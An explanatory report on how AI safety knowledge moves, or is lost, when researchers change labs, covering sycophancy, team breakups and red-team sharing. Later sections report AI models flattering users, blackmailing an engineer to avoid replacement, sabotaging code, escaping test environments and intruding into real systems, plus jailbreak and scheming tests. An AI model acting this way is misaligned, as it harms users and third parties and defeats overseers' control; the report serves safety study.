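# Does safety knowledge and responsibility travel with researchers who move between AI labs?

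## What safety knowledge is and the ways a researcher can change employer

A handful of companies, known in the field as labs, build the most capable AI systems. They include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI. These labs recruit from the same small pool of researchers, and someone who leaves one often joins a direct competitor or starts a company that may become one. Some of these researchers have spent years learning how a particular system can hurt the people who use it. Safety knowledge is what people know, or what is recorded in files, about how an AI system can cause harm and how to reduce that harm. When a researcher changes employer, some of this knowledge goes with them, some stays in the old employer's files, and some is lost entirely.

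### Four kinds of safety knowledge

A lab's safety knowledge sits in four places, and an episode at OpenAI in the spring of 2025 involved all of them. On April 24 and 25, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is the company's account of how the update got through review. The automated evaluations generally looked good, as did a small user trial, but some expert testers had indicated that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

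The testers gave a faint **warning**. A warning is a statement by staff or testers to decision-makers that a system or plan is unsafe. Unless somebody puts it in a memo or message, it survives only in the memories of those who gave or heard it. According to OpenAI, nobody doing hands-on testing had flagged sycophancy by name, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A newcomer who finds a warning as vague as "felt slightly off" in a file two years later cannot do much with it. Some of the public letters that researchers write on leaving are also vague. Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* called the letter cryptic and noted that it gave no specific reason for leaving.

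A **red-team finding** is a result from testers who deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully. It is recorded in reports and test sets, and a good one includes the prompts, replies and conditions, so that someone who never met the original tester can run the same attack on the next model. This makes it the kind of safety knowledge most likely to survive a tester's departure. OpenAI red-teamed its frontier models at the time, but it had no pre-release test that tracked sycophancy. It also had not yet made its research on emotional reliance, meaning users' dependence on a chatbot for support, part of the release process. After the withdrawal, the company began adding sycophancy tests, which are one way to let others check for a problem a tester noticed, even after that tester leaves.

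The impression came from **tacit knowledge**, which is skill and judgment that a person has but has not written down, and often cannot. OpenAI calls its hands-on testing "vibe checks" and says that they involve "judgment and taste". The contrast between tacit and explicit knowledge goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on AI coding agents, uses it to explain the difference between an engineer with years inside a company and a skilled newcomer. The sociologist Harry Collins later distinguished relational tacit knowledge, which people pick up in practice and in exchange with others, from bodily skill and from knowledge that a group holds collectively. *Hivemind* (2026) proposes software that captures tacit knowledge as people work with AI systems, but concedes that it can capture only the relational form, and only partly. The collective form matters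 most when someone leaves. No single member of a red team holds all of its shared sense of which odd results deserve a week of work, so one person cannot take it to another employer, though their absence may well damage it.

**Records of past decisions with their reasons** should be in files. They explain why a team delayed a feature or accepted a risk, and what it tried first and dropped. In practice they often lack detail. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), on software assurance, repeats the complaint that software development is an oral tradition in which people write little down, most of what they write is obsolete, and the most important part, the reasons for decisions, is lost as staff leave. OpenAI's account of the sycophancy episode is an unusually full record. It sets out the evidence the company had, what it decided, and why it came to regret the decision.

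Institutional memory is what an organization can still recall and use after the people who learned it have left. A full archive does not guarantee it, because somebody has to know that a file exists and what it means. Institutional memory can also weaken when nobody leaves, if a team is split up. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had broken up a team created in 2024 to promote the company's mission and moved its seven members to other teams. Each member kept what they knew, but the group that had shared that knowledge no longer worked together.

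### Three kinds of move

The simplest move is to **another lab**. Andrea Vallone spent three years at OpenAI, the last one leading its research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental health struggles. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reported in January 2026 that Vallone had moved to Anthropic to work under Jan Leike, a former head of safety research at OpenAI. A researcher who moves this way takes tacit knowledge and whatever they remember of warnings and findings. The transcripts, test sets, memos and decision records stay with the old lab, and a confidentiality agreement usually limits what the researcher may repeat.

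In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, as its Head of Preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. The post deals with severe risks such as cyberattacks. His move suggests that *Pathways to AGI* (2026) oversimplifies when it describes safety-minded staff as mostly leaving OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures, and expects any safety insights gained there to have limited direct effect on OpenAI's models.

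A researcher who **founds a startup** takes the same things and often takes colleagues too, so some of a team's collective knowledge can survive the move. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three other senior people to start a company called Discovery Loop. Founders leave behind the safeguards that a large lab builds around its researchers, including the red team, the test sets and the review that a launch has to pass. A founder who used to warn decision-makers now makes the decisions, and a young company may employ nobody whose job is to warn the founder.

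In a **license-and-hire deal**, a large company licenses a startup's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. The press calls this an acqui-hire, and *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mintz, calls it a "reverse acquihire". In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost the whole team of Inflection, a chatbot developer, and took a non-exclusive license to its technology, according to the *Summary of phase 1 decision* by the CMA, the UK's competition regulator. When Amazon made a similar deal with the startup Adept, about 66 percent of the staff moved, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute. Such a deal can therefore transfer most of a team's tacit knowledge at once, along with the right to use whatever the license covers. The startup remains a legal entity and keeps its users and any files the deal leaves behind, but it may have few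 people left who can interpret those files.

One career can include several of these moves. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer and part of the staff of the startup Character.AI, and Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. Lilian Weng led safety work at OpenAI until November 2024 and then co-founded the startup Thinking Machines Lab. She announced her departure in late July 2026, and days later The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). If so, OpenAI is rehiring a former safety lead after more than a year and a half, but to work on AI systems that help to improve their successors.

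### How often researchers move

The most detailed recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. Nolan reported from this data that about twelve people joined Google DeepMind for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and that this had fallen to about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio of arrivals to departures was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. Of the people who left DeepMind in the latest twelve months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

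These ratios reflect growth as well as departures. A lab of 100 researchers that loses 10 in a year has a ratio of 11 to 1 if it hires 110, but only 2 to 1 if it hires 20. Anthropic's research and engineering headcount has been growing by about 152 percent a year and DeepMind's by 27 percent, so part of the gap between their ratios must come from hiring. Fast growth also weakens institutional memory, even if nobody leaves. At 152 percent a year, about three in five staff would have been there for less than a year, and would not have been there when older decisions were made.

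The best figure for a single team comes from AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Of the 29 named authors on its paper, 13 have since left DeepMind, and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that the lab had reassigned most of the original authors over the previous year. Founding teams break up faster. Fortune (2026) reported that six of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026. Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, and *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) described a group of the company's key employees returning to OpenAI in a single week in January.

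As a rough guide to ordinary turnover, the *State of Talent Report* (2026) from the venture capital firm SignalFire puts attrition among engineers at about 9 percent. The report centers on twelve large technology companies, which do not include OpenAI or Anthropic. The previous edition did cover the labs. According to Fortune (2025), it found that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the employees it hired over the preceding two years, the highest share in the AI industry, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. The two editions measure different things, so their figures are not directly comparable.

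How much knowledge moves with these people is harder to establish than how many of them move. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million employment records to map moves between companies from 2010 to 2022 in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*. The 10 percent of firms that hired the most took 73.0 percent of incoming AI workers in 2022, up from 55.8 percent in 2010. They write that tacit knowledge travels with these workers, which is very likely true, but their data record job changes and company values, and they rely on earlier research on engineers for the claim about knowledge. Zeki's published figures do not separate safety researchers from other staff. The evidence that safety staff move between employers consists of individual cases such as Vallone, Scandinaro and Weng.

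### Does the person know, can the new employer use it, and who answers for it?

Discussions of these moves tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether the researcher still knows what they learned. The second is whether the new organization can use that knowledge, which depends on the researcher's new job, what they may lawfully say, and whether anyone there listens. The third is whether anyone is answerable if harm follows, which can mean moral responsibility, personal legal liability, or company liability. A person is morally responsible if they deserve blame for what they did or failed to do, given what they knew, regardless of the law. A person is legally liable if a court can make them pay for harm that their own wrongful conduct caused. A company is liable if it has to pay for its own failures or for what its staff did in the course of their work.

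An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A tester at a company that sells a companion chatbot spends a month posing as lonely users. In 40 of 200 long conversations, the chatbot's replies discourage the user from seeing friends or plead with the user not to log off. The tester saves the transcripts, adds the 200 opening prompts to the company's test set, and sends the head of product a memo advising against launch. The company launches anyway, and the tester resigns and joins a second lab to work on a coding assistant.

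The tester still knows the pattern and would probably recognize it within a few minutes of conversation, but will forget the exact prompts. The second lab can use almost none of this knowledge, because its coding assistant is not aimed at lonely people, the details are confidential, and no one there has a reason to ask. If a user of the companion chatbot later comes to harm, the first company, not the second, may have to answer for it despite the resignation, because it built the product, received the memo and still has it on file.

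If two years pass, the head of product also leaves, and nobody opens the test set again, the first company can no longer use its finding, but it may still be held responsible for having had it. The second lab might also start its own companion product and assign the tester to it. If the tester then sees the same pattern in early trials and says nothing, the tester has knowledge that could be used and bears some moral responsibility for the silence. Whether the second lab also "knew" is a legal question about imputation, the rule that treats an employee's knowledge as the company's.

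## What researchers bring to a new lab and what the old lab loses

Economists and management scholars have spent decades measuring what happens to a company's knowledge when its engineers leave, mostly in industries with good records, such as semiconductors, disk drives and aircraft. Those engineers knew how to make things, which is different from knowing how a chatbot can hurt someone, so the numbers do not apply directly to AI labs. They still give a rough idea of how much a new employer gains from a recruit and how quickly the old one loses knowledge.

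### What the new employer learns

Much of this research relies on patents. A patent lists the earlier patents it builds on, so if an engineer changes employer and the new employer's patents start citing the old one's, some knowledge has probably moved too. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, followed engineers who left US companies for foreign ones. They found that the hiring company learned more when it was less tied to building on its own past work (less path dependent), when the engineer's expertise was far from its own, and when the engineer worked outside its core technology.

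A companion paper, *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (2003), shows the method in more detail. It matched names on semiconductor patents and found 28 engineers who had moved from the United States to Korea or Taiwan, with 72 patents before the move and 82 after it. It then compared the patents these engineers cited after moving with similar patents they did not cite, and found that they were still building on their old employers' work. The sample is small and includes only engineers who patented in both places, so the method misses anyone who moved and then contributed nothing patentable.

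If the pattern holds for AI safety, a lab should learn most from a recruit who knows about a harm that nobody there has studied, and least from a tester hired to fit into an established red team. Esade's *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge* describes research by Pham and co-authors that suggests a reason. When the parts of a company's approach reinforce one another, employees may be reluctant to change any of them for a newcomer.

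Companies hire people whose work already interests them, which complicates the patent studies. Even before a recruit arrives, the company cites that person's patents more than similar ones. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, therefore compared the change in citations after a move with the change for a matched set of similar patents. They estimated that hiring an inventor raised a company's use of that inventor's earlier ideas by about 202 percent. Citations rose from 0.0140 to 0.0396 a year for each earlier patent. The design cannot fully rule out that companies hire people in areas they were about to enter anyway.

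Almost half of that increase came from the recruits citing their own earlier work. Colleagues who hadn't collaborated with the recruits accounted for only a third of it. The recruits' share stayed high for years, although Singh and Agrawal had expected it to shrink as colleagues picked up the ideas. They quote the economist Herbert Simon's warning against talking loosely of organizations "knowing" things, because "what has been learned is stored in individual heads". A lab that hires a safety researcher may likewise make good use of that person's knowledge on their own projects but very little elsewhere. It would then lose most of that knowledge if the person left.

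Founders seem to pass on more than employees do. *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004) studied 40 disk-drive companies started between 1977 and 1997 by former employees of existing makers. It measured technical know-how by how much data a company's drives stored per square inch, relative to the best drives on the market. Only 4 of the 40 startups began with a lower score than the founders' former employer. Among startups whose founders came from a company that had been early to sell new sizes of drive, 33 percent were early too, compared with 6.8 percent of the other startups.

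Startups inherit only a modest amount of technical know-how from their parent company, meaning the founders' former employer. In a statistical model by Agarwal and colleagues, a parent that scored 0.10 higher on know-how was associated with a startup that scored about 0.015 higher over its life. Agarwal and colleagues argue that founders transfer knowledge well because they can set a company's routines, while a recruit has to persuade colleagues and may gain from keeping knowledge private. They also found that companies strong in either technology or early market entry, but not both, produced more startups, and suggest that engineers leave when employers shelve their inventions.

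A safety researcher whose lab shelves a warning might leave for similar reasons. But the study measured storage density and speed to market, not defects or the testing that catches them. Founders can bring an old employer's speed to a startup without the people and procedures that used to slow them down.

### What the old employer forgets

Researchers who study organizational forgetting usually start from one equation:

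K(t+1) = λK(t) + q(t)

K is the stock of knowledge that an organization can use, λ is the share it keeps from one period to the next, and q is the new experience it gains in a period. If q stays constant, K eventually settles at q/(1 − λ).

In an invented example, a red team has a stock of 100 units of knowledge and keeps 60 percent of it each year, so λ = 0.6. If the team stops work and q falls to zero, 60 units are left after one year, 36 after two and 21.6 after three. To stay at 100, the team must gain 40 units a year. Now suppose that half the team leaves and the rest gain only 20 units a year. The stock drops to 80 after one year and 68 after two, and heads toward 50. This happens even if the people who left took none of the stock with them, because the remaining team gains less knowledge each year than it forgets.

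Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple introduced the forgetting term in a 1990 study of the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. They estimated that a yard kept about 75 percent of its production knowledge from one month to the next, which would leave about 3 percent after a year without production. This estimate is almost certainly too pessimistic. Thompson rebuilt the data from original records in the National Archives for *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) and found much slower forgetting.

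In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple analyzed a year and a half of weekly data from 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania and again found rapid forgetting. Experience passed between stores with the same owner but not between stores with different owners, although all 36 belonged to one franchise.

A more precise estimate comes from aircraft. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984, at a rate of 4 to 42 a year, and Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, obtained the labor hours for each plane. The 112th plane took about one-sixth as many hours as the first. After that the hours rose, which the standard learning curve can't explain because it assumes that a factory only learns. When Benkard added forgetting to the curve, the unexplained variation (the sum of squared errors) fell from 12.9 to 2.9.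 In his fuller model, the factory kept 96 percent of its experience each month, or 61 percent over a year, which is close to the invented λ above.

Lockheed could lose know-how even if no worker forgot anything. Under the union contract, one job opening could set off a chain of up to ten people changing posts, and each of them then had to learn new work. Benkard also found that experience with one version of the plane only partly helped with another. A later version had a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors, and roughly 70 percent of the production tasks overlapped. A companion chatbot and a coding assistant probably differ more than those two versions did, so a tester who moves from one to the other could lose the use of far more of their experience.

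The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes work by economists who doubt that factories lose knowledge this quickly. They studied strikes at Lockheed and at the factory that made MD-80 airliners, and found that costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had taken the strikers' places on the line, so the economists concluded that an organization loses less knowledge when its managers know how production works. Similarly, a lab might recover from losing several testers if the person who knows how to run the testing stays, but losing that one person might do more harm.

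The model treats knowledge as a quantity, which makes sense for labor hours but much less sense for a specific warning, such as the invented tester's memo advising against launching the companion chatbot. After three years, either someone at the company will be able to find and understand that memo or nobody will, so it makes little sense to say that the company has kept 22 percent of it. New experience does not replace the warning, but the model treats every unit of q as equally good. A team could therefore lose the warning, learn a great deal about cyberattacks and finish the year with a higher K.

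Lockheed also had a signal that AI labs lack. When its workforce lost skill, the next plane took more hours to build, and managers could see this in the accounts. When an AI lab forgets a warning, the loss may go unnoticed until the lab builds the product the warning was about. The lab may then relearn the lesson from an injury to a user.

### What moved with safety staff

When safety staff change labs, they may bring a research program, a method or a safety policy with them, or they may bring none of these. Outsiders can sometimes tell what moved, because researchers publish before and after a move.

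The founding of Anthropic is a clear case of a research program moving. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, and several colleagues, including Chris Olah. At OpenAI, Olah had led attempts to take neural networks apart into small, understandable pieces called circuits, and in March 2020 his team published an introduction to this work on image models. In December 2021 he and his new colleagues at Anthropic published a mathematical framework for doing the same with transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, using much of the same vocabulary.

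Methods are harder to trace to one move. Anthropic trained its early assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. Amodei had helped develop this method at OpenAI, but the 2017 paper that set it out was a joint project with DeepMind, and Jan Leike was one of its DeepMind authors. OpenAI kept the method after Amodei left. It hired Leike in early 2021, and he went on to lead its research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In the first half of 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers on assistants trained this way.

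Leike resigned in May 2024 from OpenAI, where he co-led the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. He wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month he announced that he was joining Anthropic to continue the same mission. He listed three topics for his new team: scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise work they cannot fully check; weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model's judgments help train a stronger one; and using AI to do alignment research.

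By his own account, Leike took a research agenda with him. His OpenAI team had published a paper on weak-to-strong generalization in December 2023, so Anthropic could have used the method without hiring him. Beyond the paper, Anthropic probably gained his judgment about what to try next and his ability to attract colleagues. Axios attributes both qualities to sought-after researchers in general, and notes that one or two key hires can lead to more, while a major departure can set off others. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed Leike to Anthropic in August 2024, and Andrea Vallone joined Leike's team in January 2026.

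Safety policies have spread between labs with no obvious link to researchers changing jobs. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Three months later, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which has a similar structure, and Google DeepMind published its own version in May 2024. The British government had asked labs for policies of this kind before its AI safety summit in November 2023. Public documents and government pressure are enough to explain the resemblance, even if no safety lead moved between the labs.

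For the moves of 2025 and 2026, the public record mostly shows only that people changed jobs. Schulman left Anthropic in February 2025 for the startup Thinking Machines Lab. Vallone brought Anthropic years of experience with users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, but no published Anthropic test or policy can yet be confidently traced to her arrival. Dylan Scandinaro moved the other way, from Anthropic to OpenAI, and took charge of its existing Preparedness Framework, so any influence from Anthropic would have to appear in later revisions. The effect of Lilian Weng's reported return to OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is even harder to judge, because her reported new job is not the safety role she left.

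### What happened to the teams left behind

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Leike, resigned in the same week. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after creating it, and moved its members into other research groups. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised computing power. The report is consistent with Leike's public complaint that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough.

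Schulman took over OpenAI's alignment work after Leike left, but moved to Anthropic himself less than three months later. OpenAI's promise of computing power was harder to transfer because the company had made it to a team that no longer existed.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI, broke up in October 2024 when its head, Miles Brundage, left. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready. He also explained that the team's economic research was moving to OpenAI's chief economist and that the remaining staff were joining other teams. This gave the economic research a named owner but left the other work to the people who had been doing it, who were now on different teams. Work was left to scattered staff again when OpenAI split up its seven-person mission alignment team.

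Moving staff within a company is better than losing them, but it can still make a team's knowledge harder to pass on. Hoetker and Agarwal (2007), in *Death Hurts, But It Isn't Fatal*, studied what happened to disk-drive companies' knowledge after the companies left the industry. Other companies could still use some of it, but copying it became harder without a working company as a template. A disbanded team is only loosely similar, since its members may still work nearby, but colleagues can no longer watch the team to learn how it decides that a result is serious.

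Vallone's departure appears to have gone more smoothly because her team stayed in place. An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired in November 2025 that the company was looking for a replacement and that the team would report to Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, in the meantime.

The Preparedness Framework has also outlasted several changes of leadership. OpenAI moved its first head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later changed jobs too, and in December 2025 OpenAI was advertising the post that Scandinaro then took. The framework remained public throughout, so each new head could read what the company had committed to. OpenAI could still change those commitments, and in April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category under the framework and said it would handle the risk by other means. Outsiders could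 see that change because they could compare the new version with the earlier one.

Unpublished findings may be lost if nobody is assigned to follow them up. When OpenAI reorganized these teams, its public statements covered who would lead the work or where staff would go, but they did not list unfinished tests or unresolved warnings and name a person responsible for each. OpenAI may have done this internally, as a careful manager would, but outsiders cannot check.

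### Warnings left behind at Google DeepMind

A research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, after Google agreed to supply AI to the US military for classified work, has described in detail what it is like to leave warnings behind. The account does not include the executives' side, and the scientist says that readers cannot verify its descriptions of private conversations.

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept contracts that allowed "all lawful use" of their models. According to the account, senior managers at Google said the company would not sign such a deal. The scientist wrote them a memo explaining why it probably would, and organized a petition to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, which about 250 colleagues signed. The scientist then spent vacation days drafting a 25-page proposal. It would have required human control over the use of force,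 barred the use of AI to profile people not already under investigation, and set up a seven-person body to review military contracts.

The scientist sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who asked for two senior policy staff to evaluate it. The scientist met some of the two staff members' subordinates but says no evaluation came back. In late April the press reported that Google had signed an agreement for "any lawful government purpose". Under the reported wording, the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions.

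These warnings concerned a contract rather than a test result, and Google's leaders may have had reasons for signing that the account leaves out. The memo and the petition presumably remain in Google's systems, but their author has left the company. Dean, the executive who received the petition, left in August 2026 to start a company. Anyone at Google who wanted to revisit the decision could no longer ask either of them about it.

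No other lab gained the scientist's knowledge by hiring them either. The scientist turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when the account came out. The scientist did make some of the knowledge public by publishing a version of the proposal that any AI company could adopt. The account also contains a technical argument that other labs can use. One way to catch a deceptive AI system is to read the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and the scientist argues that an isolated military network would by default have nobody trained to do this.

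### Do departures spread good practice or weaken the lab?

Some people see this movement between labs as healthy because researchers carry good practice with them. There is decent evidence for part of this view, since recruits keep using their old ideas and founders pass on some of what they learned.

The old employer may also learn from the departure. *Should auld acquaintance be forgot* (Corredoira and Rosenkopf, 2010) examined 154 semiconductor companies between 1980 and 1995. After a company lost an employee, it became more likely to cite the new employer's patents, even after allowing for other links between the companies, such as alliances. The effect was stronger when the two companies were far apart, which suggests former colleagues were passing on news the old employer would otherwise have missed. Safety researchers also keep in touch with old colleagues, although confidentiality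 agreements limit what they may share.

The usual reply is that each departure weakens the lab the researcher leaves. Corredoira and Rosenkopf also cite research finding that law firms were less likely to survive after partners left, and similar results for Dutch accounting firms. Those firms depend on a few people whom clients trust, and a safety team can depend as heavily on a few people whom executives will listen to. OpenAI's alignment research lost two leaders in three months in 2024. Even a very good third leader would have needed time to learn which results had worried the first leader.

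Hiring can hide this loss. OpenAI hired far more researchers than it lost in 2025, but none of the new hires could remember a warning from before they arrived. In the model's terms, a fast-growing lab can have a high q and still lose the piece of K it needs.

Both sides are probably right, but about different kinds of knowledge. A researcher can bring a general method, such as a way of training a model or organizing a red team, to a second lab without the first one losing it. The case for movement is strongest for such methods, though labs can also copy them from papers and published test results. When a researcher leaves with a warning about one company's product, the old lab still needs the warning but has lost the person most likely to repeat it, and the new lab may have no use for it and no right to hear it.

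None of the studies described here measures either effect for AI safety. They measure patent citations, storage density, pizza costs and hours of factory labor. Measuring what the old lab loses would require its list of open safety findings before and after a departure, including who was responsible for each. For the new lab, we would need to know whether it began using tests or safeguards that it would not otherwise have used. Most of the records needed are inside the labs.

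## How red-team findings reach other labs without the people who made them

A lab can learn about a danger discovered at another lab without hiring the people who discovered it. It may hear about it from a published report, a confidential exchange between companies, or an outside tester who works for both labs. The finding usually loses detail on the way.

### From the test to a reader at another lab

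In the earlier invented example, a tester found that a companion chatbot discouraged lonely users from seeing friends, or pleaded with them not to log off, in 40 of 200 long conversations. In this version, the company delays the launch and the tester stays.

The record of a red-team finding is most complete during the test, when the tester has the prompts, the transcripts and the exact version of the chatbot. Even then, it leaves out failed approaches and the hunches behind successful ones, because testers don't write down everything they try.

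The **internal report** reduces 200 transcripts to a failure rate of 20 percent, a few examples and a severity rating, and context about the model is easily lost. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers say they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was in order to fix a flaw. Most of the forms for reporting flaws have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Legal caution can also keep information out of the report. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites legal scholars who warn that fear of lawsuits may deter companies from recording risks, because the record could help a plaintiff prove negligence.

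Next, the company **fixes the problem or accepts the risk**. Suppose retraining cuts the number of failed conversations from 40 to 6, and the head of product approves the launch. Another lab would want to know why 6 was acceptable. Perhaps the remaining failures were mild, or a competitor was about to launch. The company has commercial and legal reasons to keep its reasoning private.

In the public summary, the company may then report in a single sentence that testers saw some encouragement of emotional reliance and that it reduced this behavior. The company could publish these particular prompts at little risk, but prompts from a finding about weapons or hacking could give attackers a working method. As a result, labs can often describe the most dangerous findings least in public.

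The reader at another lab can't tell from that sentence whether the problem appeared only in long conversations or whether their own model is likely to share it. They have a reason to look for it, but they would need to write their own 200 prompts and persuade someone to pay for the testing.

### System cards and public notices

A lab publishes a system card with a new model to describe how it tested the model and what it found. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 has a section on "opportunistic blackmail". In the test, the model was given information that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the model threatened to expose the affair in most runs.

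Researchers then put other companies' models in the same kind of scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. The failure was therefore not unique to Claude, though rates from an invented scenario don't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. The test was easy to move between models because it consisted of fictional text that any model could read, and the failure was easy to recognize.

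Anthropic tested its rivals' models for this behavior itself, so the case provides little evidence about whether rivals read system cards and act on them. A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), described four more failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. One co-author is from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.

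Better evidence of one lab acting on another's disclosure comes from July 2026. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent was a combination of its own models, which had escaped from an isolated test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organizations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

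Some outsiders wanted more detail than OpenAI's first notice gave. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asking for "far more details" so that others could learn from the incident. OpenAI added some details on July 28 and 29, after Anthropic had found its own cases.

More detail might not have helped Anthropic much, because the causes were different. OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw. At Anthropic, a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left test machines connected to the internet. The notice was useful to Anthropic mainly because it gave the lab a reason to check whether any of its models had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off. Anthropic could check because it had kept the transcripts;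 a lab that had deleted them would not have found its own problem.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and they published the results in August.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed their built-in instructions well when a user tried to override them. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safeguards. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. o3 and Sonnet 4 did best in tests for scheming, the deceptive pursuit of a hidden aim.

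Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini in line with its own models but was concerned about how easily people could misuse GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic also found some sycophancy in every model it tested except o3. OpenAI had withdrawn a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that spring.

OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. It seems to have gained more from Anthropic's unfamiliar scenarios, which covered topics such as spirituality, whistleblowing and bizarre behavior. By the time of publication, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, so some results described models it was already replacing.

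Saved red-team prompts record the attacks people found, but not their skill at finding more. In one test, OpenAI replayed to Claude the exact user messages that its human red-teamers had used to make particular OpenAI models break their instructions. The Claude models did slightly better than o3. OpenAI had expected this because the conversations were aimed at its own models, and it cautioned that other models might have weaknesses the test did not cover. A red-teamer working on Claude would have adapted each message to Claude's last reply. A model that passes another lab's test set may therefore still fail when red-teamers attack it directly.

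### Confidential sharing and outside testers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what the agreement covers: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security purposes, such as designing tests or improving safeguards.

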